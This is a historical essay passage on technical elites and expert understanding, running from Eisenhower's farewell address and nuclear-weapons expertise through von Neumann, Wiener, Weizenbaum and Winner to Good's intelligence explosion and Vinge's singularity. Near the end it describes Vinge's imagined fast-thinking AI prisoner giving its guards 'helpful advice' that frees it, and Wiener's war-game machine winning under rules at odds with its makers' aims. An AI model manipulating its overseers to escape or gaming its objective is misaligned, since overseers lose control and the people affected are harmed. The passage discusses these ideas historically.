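The origin of "military-industrial complex" is less clear. Williams remembered changing "war-based" to "military", but in 2010 the Eisenhower Library released 21 more drafts, which Moos's son had found in a family boathouse. *Papers shed new light on Eisenhower's farewell address*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the word "military" was there from the first draft. Schlesinger, in *Fifty Years of the Military-Industrial Complex ... Drafting Ike's Farewell*, writes that a version from early December warned of a "military-industrial-scientific complex", and that the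 president's science adviser persuaded him to drop "scientific". Even so, on the night of the speech Eaton (1961), in *Eisenhower cautions against 'Military-Industrial Complex' in farewell address*, reported that the president had warned against "a military-scientific industrial elite".

At Eisenhower's last press conference the next morning, the only question specifically about the speech came from Lillian Levy of Science Service, a news agency, who asked what steps would prevent the scientific elite from capturing policy. Eisenhower replied that he knew of nothing except "an alert and informed citizenry" (*The President's News Conference*, 1961). He then complained that almost every magazine carried pictures of the Titan and Atlas missiles, so that Americans were coming to think that weapons were all the country cared about. His answer makes more sense as a concern about companies selling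 missiles than as a fear of government by physicists.

Herbert York, a physicist, had served on Eisenhower's science committee and then run research at the Defense Department. In *Eisenhower's other warning*, a 1977 letter in Physics Today, he wrote that the president had meant "hard-sell technologists". By his account, they exploited the panic over Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, launched by the Soviet Union in October 1957. They invented a "missile gap", proposed expensive, complicated weapons to close it, and called anyone who doubted them technically backward. James Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser, also remembered the president's anger at the aerospace press.

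Both men had some reason to prefer to read Eisenhower's warning as being about other scientists. But his later remarks support their reading. Rigden reports that shortly before Eisenhower died, he asked Killian about "my scientists" and said they were one of the few groups in Washington who seemed to be there to help the country rather than themselves.

Eisenhower had also seen how a few experts can narrow a president's choices. In June 1955, when he was interested in a ban on nuclear tests, he discussed it with Teller, Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. All three opposed it, and Teller called an end to testing "a crime against humanity". After Sputnik, Eisenhower gave a committee of outside scientists direct access to him. Its leading members told him that American weapons were ahead of Soviet ones and that a ban would preserve the lead. In 1958 the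 committee recommended an end to testing in principle, with one dissenting vote. (He left office without a treaty.)

The change came from better access to rival experts. Public alarm about radioactive fallout had put pressure on the president, but ordinary citizens could not have told him how the two arsenals compared, because that information was secret. A president could also get rid of his new advisers, as Richard Nixon did in 1973, when he abolished the whole advisory system after his scientists had raised doubts about a missile defence system and a supersonic airliner that he wanted.

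### A priesthood for a very long time

Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, worried more about scientists in general than Eisenhower seems to have. In *The New Priesthood* (1965) he argued that scientific advisers had become a priesthood because they spoke a language few others understood and gave their advice in private. Congress was voting billions for projects its members could not assess. Lapp feared a small group would settle national policy without even trying to explain the issues to the public, and he wanted scientists to argue openly.

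In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and for months the Atomic Energy Commission said little about how far such fallout could spread. The physicist Ralph Lapp estimated the spread from public information and published his results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Commission released its own account in February 1955. Most readers could not have checked either set of calculations, but officials could no longer avoid the subject by saying nothing.

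Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and had sat on Eisenhower's science committee, supported nuclear power but wanted something like a priesthood to oversee it. In a 1972 article in *Science*, he wrote that nuclear engineers had made "a Faustian bargain with society". They could offer almost unlimited energy, but society would have to maintain institutions more watchful and longer-lived than any it was used to, because reactors need constant care and some of their waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years. He noted that nuclear weapons had already produced a kind of military priesthood to guard against accidental use, and he expected civilian nuclear power to need something similar, possibly for longer.

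The experts in Weinberg's scheme would be custodians. He thought the bargain was worth making but said that nuclear scientists could not make the choice on society's behalf. Later generations can't easily get out of it, because even if they voted to close every reactor, they would still need people who knew how to look after the waste. In Forster's story, the Machine's dependants died because nobody alive could repair it, and Weinberg was in effect proposing never to let that kind of knowledge lapse. A society that takes his advice could replace particular experts but would always need such a group.

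In another essay that year, Weinberg used the term "trans-science" for questions that look scientific but that science cannot answer. One was whether a very low dose of radiation slightly increases mutations. He estimated that detecting a half-per-cent increase by direct experiment would take about eight billion mice. He thought scientists should say where their knowledge of such questions stopped, and that the public had a right to take part in the debate that followed.

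### Guardianship and Dahl's reply

York's letter described a view that was by then common among scientists and the public. In this view, weapons had become so complicated that only weapons experts could decide whether the country needed them, and only people who knew all the secrets could judge arms control. The political scientist Robert Dahl called the general form of this view guardianship, meaning rule by a minority said to be specially qualified by knowledge and virtue. He took the argument for it seriously in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and traced it back to Plato.

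The case for guardianship starts from a premise almost everyone accepts, that some people, such as small children, are not competent to run their own affairs. Governing a country is much harder than governing oneself. It requires an understanding of what is good for people, a steady will to pursue it, and technical knowledge of how to bring it about. Most adults have little time or inclination to acquire all this. A mistake with nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people, and nobody could correct it at the next election. It therefore seems reckless to leave such decisions to people who do not know what a warhead does, when others have spent their lives studying the question.

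Dahl agreed that most citizens knew very little about nuclear strategy, but he denied that this qualified anyone else to rule. Experts are specialists, and a person who understands warheads may know nothing about Soviet politics or the economics of defence. More importantly, technical knowledge does not settle the main questions. Even if every adviser agreed that one policy carried a one-in-a-hundred chance of nuclear war, while another nearly removed that risk but abandoned an ally to invasion, someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept and for whose sake. Physicists have no special training in making that choice, and Dahl did not think that philosophers had a body of proven moral knowledge that could settle it.

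He added that even wise guardians might not stay virtuous once nobody could remove them, as Bakunin had said of his academy of scientists. He also rejected the comparison with doctors, because a people cannot ignore or replace its guardians the way patients can their doctors.

The argument about values seems to me stronger against rule by experts than for any particular alternative. Presidents and voters have no special moral competence either. Values also depend on facts, and a citizen who badly misjudges the chance of war may choose a policy that defeats her own aims. To help citizens learn, Dahl proposed in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) choosing perhaps a thousand people by lot to study one issue for a year or so with expert help. To study nuclear weapons, they would presumably need the government to trust them with some secrets.

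During an attack, a president might also have only minutes to decide, too little time to consult anybody. Dahl's argument fits slower decisions better, such as how many weapons to build and whether ever to use them first. The public could in principle have settled those questions years in advance, but it mostly had not. Yet the person with authority to order a launch was an elected politician, often with no more technical knowledge than Truman, rather than a qualified guardian. Americans had accepted much of the secrecy of guardianship without requiring the expertise that supposedly justified it.

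### Three physicists with a library

In spring 1964 managers at the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two that designed American nuclear weapons, began a secret test of the assumption that knowledge of how to design the bomb remained with a few people. They called it the Nth Country Experiment, because analysts had been worrying about which "Nth country" would get the bomb next. Its aim, quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, was to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons", could produce a credible design from unclassified material.

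The first two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for a regular job at the laboratory the next year. They could read anything in the open literature and use computers for calculations, but had to avoid classified information. They still needed security clearances, because anything they invented would immediately be secret.

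According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow might accidentally tell the physicists they were on the right track. The managers had expected the work to take a year, but it took about three years and roughly three person-years of effort. It ended with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967.

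Dobson and Selden then toured government agencies, giving secret briefings in the style of the television news. They did not learn how they had done until after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report, told Dobson that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a memo inviting officials to one of the briefings, Fulton, a State Department official, noted that the three had worked part-time.

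When someone in the audience asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory selected its recruits strictly and these men ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Los Alamos scientists had not known, and they could draw on two decades of published research. But they chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care less about scientific appeal and more about quick results.

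The experiment is good evidence that secrecy no longer protected the basic design, but weak evidence about building a weapon, because nobody built one and Livermore's experts judged the design on paper. The physicists had enough detail for a machine shop to work from, but they assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, explosives plants and several hundred employees. According to estimates in their report, a typical plant to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run.

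### What a paper design leaves out

Frank told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer understanding. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) gathered the evidence for this view in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Following Collins's work on lasers, they asked how much of weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff about how designers work, without seeking security clearance, and compared the histories of several national programmes.

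The first designers of nuclear weapons badly underestimated the job. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for Los Alamos, that autumn, had room for 18 senior physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the increase came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but much of it came from engineering work that the physicists had assumed would be easy. Eugene Wigner, later a Nobel laureate, had advised Teller not to join because he thought it would be obvious how to put the bomb together once the material was available.

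Soviet designers set out to copy the American bomb, using Fuchs's description of it. They had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos also tried to copy the bomb, and took even longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that such programmes looked more like reinvention than copying.

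These dates alone don't prove the argument. Much of the Soviet delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war, as the two sociologists acknowledged, and a shortage of plutonium would have held up even a well-trained team. The interviews are better evidence because they concern design itself. The laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines for simulating explosions, but the designers insisted that human judgement was still necessary. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and many were retiring. Older experts may overrate skills that only they have, but these designers, unlike Dobson and Selden, had seen their predictions succeed and fail in real tests.

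MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if nobody trained a new generation, most of this skill would die with the people who had it, and the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented nuclear weapons. A later government could still build them but would have to relearn much of the work. Ritchie (2023) extended the idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, arguing that lasting disarmament would mean dismantling the materials and institutions behind the weapons as well as letting the skills fade.

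MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged limits to their claim. Anyone starting again would know that the task was possible and roughly how hard it was. Some of the necessary skills also exist in civilian nuclear power and ordinary military engineering. They also could not rule out that people willing to take short cuts, as South Africa's designers had done to some extent, could make a crude weapon fairly quickly.

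The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Dobson and Selden showed that a few able people could get from public principles to a plausible design. MacKenzie and Spinardi showed that turning a design into a dependable weapon takes many more skills, which written documents convey badly. By the 1960s, understanding of the principle had spread beyond a small elite, but in the 1990s a very small group still had the judgement that comes from practice. Its members worked for governments that could cut their budgets or stop their tests, and the United States stopped testing in 1992. Many designers dreaded having to vouch for weapons from simulations alone.

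Skill was also only part of what a new nuclear state needed. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists enriched uranium or plutonium first, and goes on to include money, processing plants and organisations able to manage large construction projects. Governments can watch plants and guard material much more easily than they can guard an idea. (Companies that restrict access to AI models have a harder job in this respect, because a thief can copy a model's files.)

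In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In the mid-1990s MacKenzie and Spinardi counted six countries that had exploded a nuclear device and three more that could make one or once could. The difficulty of building a bomb explains some of the gap, but many countries with excellent physicists and plenty of money had decided against it. South Africa's government had built six bombs and then dismantled them while the people who knew how to make them were still alive.

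## Von Neumann's remark and the limits of a single mind, 1950 to 1980

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician, came about as close as anyone in the 1950s to belonging to a ruling technical elite. He had worked on the atomic bomb and on early computers, he chaired a government committee on long-range missiles, and in October 1954 President Eisenhower named him to the Atomic Energy Commission. Writers on the technological singularity usually trace the word to him, based on a single sentence that his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, wrote after von Neumann's death.

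### What Ulam reported

Von Neumann's remark appears in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary written for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. He wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue as before.

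This is Ulam's paraphrase. He put von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the sentence before it, but not here. He gave no date for the conversation and did not make clear who came up with the word "singularity". The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that Ulam sent Oppenheimer a draft in December 1957, "written in haste", which already contained the sentence, and that Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. Oppenheimer had known von Neumann well, so the remark presumably didn't strike him as out of character.

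Ulam claimed only that technology and ways of living were changing faster and faster, and that it looked as though this might lead to a break after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He did not write that humanity would end or that machines would outthink people, and he did not mention understanding, let alone a small group who would still understand when everyone else had stopped. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind and not the creation of superhuman minds, which Vinge considered central to the idea.

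Backreaction (2014), a physics blog, focuses on the word "essential", which has an exact meaning in mathematics. A singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/*z* has a simple one at zero, because its size grows without limit as *z* gets closer. The function e^(1/*z*) has an essential singularity at zero, where the result depends on the direction of approach. The function grows without limit if *z* approaches through positive numbers, shrinks to zero if *z* approaches through negative numbers, and circles faster and faster without settling if *z* approaches along the imaginary axis. On a strict reading, then, the conversation was about a point at which extrapolation fails, not about progress becoming infinite.

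It may be a mistake to read the remark so strictly. In his next paragraph, Ulam described von Neumann's habit of making ironic comments on history in mathematical language, and the remark could easily have been one of them. Von Neumann's predictions were also fallible. Ulam credited him with amazingly good guesses about the Second World War, but after the war von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, and it did not come.

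In *Can We Survive Technology* (von Neumann, 1955), an essay for *Fortune* magazine, von Neumann described a rapidly maturing crisis and blamed it on a world that had become too small and too poorly organised for its technology. He also remarked that attempts to keep military science apart from open science succeeded for perhaps half a decade, so he probably did not expect a few experts to keep a lasting monopoly of knowledge.

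### A quotation without a source

No good source supports another statement often credited to von Neumann, that technological progress will become "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". Danaylov, in his 2012 list of definitions, called it von Neumann's "alleged definition" and gave no reference. *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* (Socrates, 2025), an article on the same website, instead called it von Neumann's "own working definition", also without a reference.

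The nearest earlier wording seems to be Vinge's. On a slide for his September 2005 conference talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) mentioned the idea that progress "may become incomprehensibly complex and rapid" and referred his audience to Ulam's obituary. The words were Vinge's gloss on Ulam's account. In a 2008 interview, later published by Orban (2024) in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he similarly credited von Neumann with a vision of progress too fast for people to understand. Orban dated the idea to the 1940s, which the obituary doesn't support either. A reader could easily have changed "complex" to "complicated", reversed the order and added quotation marks, though nobody has shown that this happened.

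The misquotation matters because it adds the idea of comprehension, which was not in Ulam's sentence. Readers who rely on it will think von Neumann worried that people would fail to understand technology. Even the misquotation contains nothing about experts who do understand it.

### A third of mathematics

Another remark in the obituary has much more to do with technical elites, and it is better sourced, because Ulam was reporting one of von Neumann's published articles. Von Neumann had lamented that no one person could any longer have more than a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics. Few people were better placed to judge, since he had done important work in set theory, quantum mechanics, game theory, fluid dynamics and computing.

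Von Neumann's own first major paper had been too difficult for most of his colleagues. Around 1922 the editors of a German journal received a long manuscript from him, then an unknown author, and sent it to Abraham Fraenkel, a leading set theorist, because it seemed incomprehensible. Fraenkel told Ulam that he hadn't understood everything in it either, but had understood enough to see that it was outstanding. For a while he was perhaps the only reader besides von Neumann who could vouch for the work. He invited von Neumann to visit and pressed him to write a less formal essay to prepare readers for it. Fraenkel published the essay in 1925, and the original paper came out only in 1928.

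A simple calculation shows how expertise narrows. Suppose that the knowledge in a field doubles every 15 years, and that one person can hold a fixed amount of it. Over 60 years the knowledge doubles four times, so the share that one person can hold falls to a sixteenth of what it was. If the best mathematicians of 1955 could each hold a third of the subject, their successors in 2015 could each hold a forty-eighth, or about 2 per cent. Covering the whole field would have taken three people in 1955 and 48 in 2015, with no overlap in what they knew. If each person in 2015 spent a quarter of his capacity on learning what the others knew, it would take 64.

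The doubling time is plausible. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, estimated in the early 1960s that the scientific literature doubled every ten to fifteen years. But the number of papers is an imperfect measure of knowledge. Many papers repeat one another, some are wrong, and a good theory can replace many special cases, so undergraduates now learn in a term what took several generations to work out. A sixteenth is therefore probably too low, although the share does seem to have fallen.

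### Measuring the burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones modeled and tested this idea in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008). In his model, each new generation of inventors has to learn more before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer, which leaves fewer years to work, or learn a narrower field, which leaves them less able to do anything alone. Those who specialize need colleagues who know the rest. The model therefore predicts that inventors' starting age, specialization and team size will rise together.

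Jones looked for these trends in records of individual American inventors and found all three. Inventors' age at first patent rose by a little over half a year per decade, and the chance that an inventor working alone would switch fields fell by about 6 per cent per decade. The records also fitted a less obvious prediction of the model, that inventors in fields with a great deal of earlier knowledge would be more specialised and work in larger teams but would not start noticeably later than inventors elsewhere. They apparently dealt with having more to learn by narrowing their subject instead of staying at school longer.

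The pattern extends to the most celebrated researchers. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2010) found that Nobel prizewinners and great inventors at the end of the twentieth century were about six years older on average when they did their famous work than those at the beginning. The later group began producing major ideas at an age about eight years older, and did not make up for the delay by producing more late in their careers.

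*The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) measures team size across 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Team papers also attracted more citations than single-author papers, and their advantage grew over time.

Author lists may have grown longer for reasons other than individuals knowing less. Laboratories have bought bigger machines that take more people to run, email has made collaboration easier, and scientists whose careers depend on publications have reason to put their names on as many papers as possible. Wuchty and colleagues could largely rule out machines as the explanation, because social scientists, who mostly work without them, wrote 17.5 per cent of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5 per cent in 2000. They had less evidence for ruling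 out email and career incentives.

A later study by Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016) comes closer to isolating the effect of knowledge. Soviet mathematicians had been well ahead of the West in some branches of mathematics but not others, and much of their work was hard to get abroad. When the Soviet Union collapsed, a large amount of it quickly became available. Mathematicians elsewhere then began working in larger teams, and team size grew more in the branches where the Soviets had been strong. Email and career pressure affected every branch, so they can't easily explain the difference.

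Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. They found that large teams tended to develop existing ideas, while small teams and single authors were more likely to produce work that later researchers cited instead of earlier work. Critics have replied that lengthening reference lists distort this measure. If the finding holds, a few people can still start something new, even though developing it fully takes many more.

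Specialisation makes it harder for outsiders to check any given claim, because fewer people can judge it. In that respect it strengthens the worry about technical elites. But it also makes experts depend on one another, and a group that understood the whole of a modern technology would have to be fairly large. Large groups find it harder to keep secrets and to agree on what they want, which would make it harder for them to conspire.

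### Wiener and Samuel on machines that outrun their makers

Computers raised a problem that more education or better teamwork might not solve. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described it in *Science* in May 1960. He thought that machines could go beyond their designers' limitations, and that those that did could be "both effective and dangerous". He rejected the belief, which many people found comforting, that a machine can do only what its designer understands.

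Wiener granted that people could in principle understand every part of what a machine did, but understanding might take much longer than the machine needed to act, perhaps years or even generations. By then, criticism would come too late to control what the machine did. He concluded that people who start a machine they can't interrupt in time should first be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. He imagined a machine trained on war games to decide when to press the button. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules while destroying everything of value, including the country.

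Wiener had taken some of his evidence from Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a program that learned to play draughts. Samuel gave the program a list of 38 features of a position that might matter, such as how freely the pieces could move. It used 16 at a time and adjusted their weights as it played. Samuel reported in 1959 that after eight or ten hours of play it could beat him.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September, and he was not pleased. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote. It had no will, and nothing came out of it that somebody had not put in. Any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from them by rules that the programmer had laid down. One machine might even design a better one, he allowed, but only after someone had instructed it how to proceed. (I. J. Good, a British statistician, made much more of that possibility five years later.)

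The two men were partly arguing about different things. Samuel denied that machines could want anything, but Wiener's argument requires only that a programmer can write rules without foreseeing where they lead, as Samuel had done when his program beat him. Samuel did have the practical advantage of a small program. He could print out its 16 weights whenever he liked and see which features it had come to weight most heavily, so he was able to understand it eventually.

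Samuel's picture is more reassuring than Wiener's, but it leaves more room for a ruling elite. If machines only carry out their programmers' intentions, whoever employs the programmers can rule through the machines. In Wiener's account, programmers are in much the same position as everyone else once a machine is running. They have considerable power because they choose its goal and start it, but they exercise that power before they understand what will happen.

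### Weizenbaum's incomprehensible programs

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that by the 1970s people had already lost their understanding of many programs, even though machine learning was not the cause. He had become famous for ELIZA, a simple program from the mid-1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, and had been disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) has a chapter on programs that nobody understood.

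His explanation was mundane. Teams of programmers built large systems over many years, and most of the original team had left by the time an organisation began to rely on one. Their successors fixed faults with patches they only partly understood. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer also at MIT, had observed in 1967 that a programmer in this position begins to hope instead of know.

Weizenbaum concluded that computers were helping to make decisions with programs that "no one any longer knows explicitly or understands", so nobody could state the rules behind those decisions. He also concluded that nobody dared to change the rules much, because a large alteration might break the whole system beyond repair. He made an exception for programs based on a well-developed theory. One such program worked out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements, and people could understand it because they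 understood the chemistry.

He did not try to count the systems in this state, but a manager who had built one of the largest gave a similar description. Fred Brooks had run the development of IBM's OS/360, an operating system on which more than a thousand people worked at its peak. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he estimated that each repair to a program had a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing another fault. His remedy was to have one person, or a very few who thought alike, control the design, an arrangement he called "an aristocracy that needs no apology". Brooks was writing about software, not government, but it is striking that an experienced engineer who saw understanding become scattered wanted to put a small elite in control.

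Weizenbaum was probably too pessimistic about change. In the late 1990s organisations all over the world went through decades-old programs that stored years as two digits and would misread the year 2000. Often the programmers had left long before and the documentation was poor. The repairs were enormously expensive, but most of the systems kept working afterwards. People can sometimes recover lost understanding if they have a deadline and are willing to pay.

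Weizenbaum's most memorable example fits his argument less well than he thought. President Nixon bombed Cambodia in secret from 1969, and in Weizenbaum's account someone rigged the Pentagon's computers to turn true reports of the air strikes into false ones. Senior officials who were proud of their access to secret reports read the false ones and believed them. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later complained of having become a slave to "these damned computers". But whoever arranged the falsification knew exactly how it worked. The officials were misled by a few people who understood one part of the system, and by their own habit of not checking. The orders had come from a president who need not have known anything about computers.

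Weizenbaum insisted that talk of technology running out of control soothes the consciences of the people making the decisions. He wrote that such people still existed, however hard they were to find.

### Winner and the experts who do not rule

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, made the most thorough case against the idea of a knowing elite in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He reviewed the literature on rule by experts, from Bacon and Veblen to the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who argued in 1967 that power in large corporations had passed from owners to committees of specialists. Winner agreed that modern societies rely heavily on such people but doubted that this means they govern.

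Each expert understands a small part of a system and takes the rest on trust, as everybody else does, so nobody has the overall knowledge that the theory of technocracy requires of rulers. Experts also have less freedom than rulers need, because a large system needs certain things to keep running. Cars, for example, need roads, fuel, traffic police and insurance, so an engineer who decides to build a road is often only supplying what earlier decisions have made necessary.

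Winner went further and argued that people adjust their aims to suit the equipment they have, which he called reverse adaptation. After the Moon landings, for example, NASA had rockets, launch sites and thousands of skilled employees, and it needed a new purpose to justify keeping them. The staff of such an organisation look for missions that suit their skills, lobby for money and sincerely believe in the work, without anyone having to seize power or deceive the public.

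Winner's argument is a stronger objection to Bernal's forecast than Veblen's complaint is. Veblen described engineers who understood industry but did not control it, while the experts Winner described have neither understanding nor control. A revolution that put them in charge would change little, because they would inherit the same machinery and the same need to keep it going. Winner therefore proposed changing the machinery, with technologies that non-experts could readily understand and people could easily alter. He also suggested taking some systems apart, or doing without them for a while, to find out how they had been affecting the people who used them.

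Winner's account is persuasive about understanding but less so about control. A company director may not understand his firm's computers any better than Moorer did, and the need to keep the firm running limits his choices. But he can still close a factory, and its workers can't stop him. Weizenbaum had already noticed that people in charge would like others to believe that nobody is.

Winner gave a good example of this himself in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", where he retold the historian Robert Ozanne's account of a Chicago factory that made harvesting machines. In the mid-1880s its owner, Cyrus McCormick II, was fighting a union of skilled iron moulders, and he spent about half a million dollars on new moulding machines that unskilled men could operate. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he scrapped them after three years, but by then the union was gone.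 McCormick surely knew much less about casting iron than the men he had driven out, but he owned the foundry and had enough money to bear the losses from the machines.

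## Vinge's singularity and the people it would leave behind, 1965 to 2010

Arthur Samuel had accepted that one machine might design a better one if somebody told it how. I. J. Good, who had helped Alan Turing break German naval codes during the Second World War, considered what would happen if a machine could do this without instructions.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, and that machine could design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, he wrote,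 provided the first machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument doesn't settle how large each improvement would be, and the outcome depends on that. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale. If each later gain is nine-tenths as large as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 100 points, but if each is a tenth larger, the total has no limit. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, so he assumed that the gains would not shrink.

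Good was less sure that people would like the result. He guessed that the work of the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million and that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth perhaps a million times as much, but he was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative. Even so, he began the paper by declaring that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. In a Gizmodo excerpt from his book on AI, James Barrat points out that people who quote Good almost always leave this sentence out. According to Barrat, Good suspected by 1998 that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

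Good wrote about "us" and "man" and did not divide humanity into experts and everyone else. His proviso puts even the machine's builders in the position of Hardwig's layperson, since they would have to ask the machine how to control it. They would be worse off than most laypeople because they could not get a second opinion from an equally capable expert.

### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He thought that if people ever created a mind equal to their own, new ideas would soon stop coming from humans, and what followed would be in some sense unknowable. He made this argument in a short column for *Omni*, a popular science magazine, in January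 1983.

In the column he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, which physicists' ordinary models cannot describe. He thought the problem already troubled his fellow writers, because they could no longer plausibly extrapolate to an interstellar future. In his view, a writer setting a story more than a century ahead had to imagine a nuclear war in between that slowed progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

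Ten years later Vinge spoke at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected minds greater than human within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways in which they might arise:

- People might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
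- The connection between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counted as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Most people who discussed the singularity had only AI in mind, but Vinge thought that networks and interfaces might lead to it sooner, because building on human minds ought to be easier than working out what a mind is and making one from nothing. He called this approach intelligence amplification, a term that now usually covers biological improvement as well. He noted that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

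Vinge argued by analogy that the results would be beyond human understanding. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a mind that could run such simulations much faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans had left the animals.

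People could eventually understand a mind that differed from theirs only in speed. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its guards, so that one minute for them is almost two years for the prisoner. It could easily devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. Given enough time, the guards could still follow its reasoning afterwards, much as Wiener thought people could eventually understand a machine that had acted too fast for them. Vinge called this kind of faster mind weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

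The claim that no human could understand the singularity depends on strong superhumanity being possible, and Vinge had little evidence that it is. He admitted that he had only analogies to describe what would happen a month or two after the singularity.

Vinge thought the decisive event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and he imagined one of them protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters". These researchers have the best access to the machine and presumably understood it better than anyone else beforehand, but afterwards they are as lost as the public. He also thought no government could keep the technology from being built, because the advantages of automation were so great that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

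### What Vinge wrote about an elite

Vinge used the word "elite" twice in the essay, first in a list of symptoms that people might notice as the singularity approached. Software for algebra and engineering design already spared people much low-level drudgery, and he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs. He wrote that truly productive work was becoming "the domain of a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity".

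This was a forecast about employment. A designer whose software lets her do the work of fifty people is more valuable than before, but she may still take orders from whoever pays her, as Veblen's engineers did. Vinge also expected the fraction to keep shrinking until machines could do everything better and no productive human elite was left.

The next symptom on his list was that ideas were, he thought, spreading faster. When he began writing, a radical idea took decades to become familiar, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older. If he was right, a small group would have trouble keeping a discovery to itself for long. But Vinge was describing how soon the public gets used to an idea, which is much easier than learning to act on it. Everyone who tried to build the laser in Collins's study using only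 journal articles failed.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than AI, since people would be taking part in the change instead of watching it. But an unnamed informal reviewer pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge did not dispute this. He wrote that evolution had taught humans to treat competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be much kinder than a person with vastly greater powers and the old instincts. Amplifying everyone together, through an internet that woke up along with all mankind, would be more egalitarian, but he noted that people could see that as a nightmare too.

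In a bracketed remark elsewhere in the essay, Vinge considered software that would help groups work together. He meant it for teams with a shared project. In political meetings, he thought, it "would simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". He recognised that a technology that made a group cleverer might do nothing to distribute power within it.

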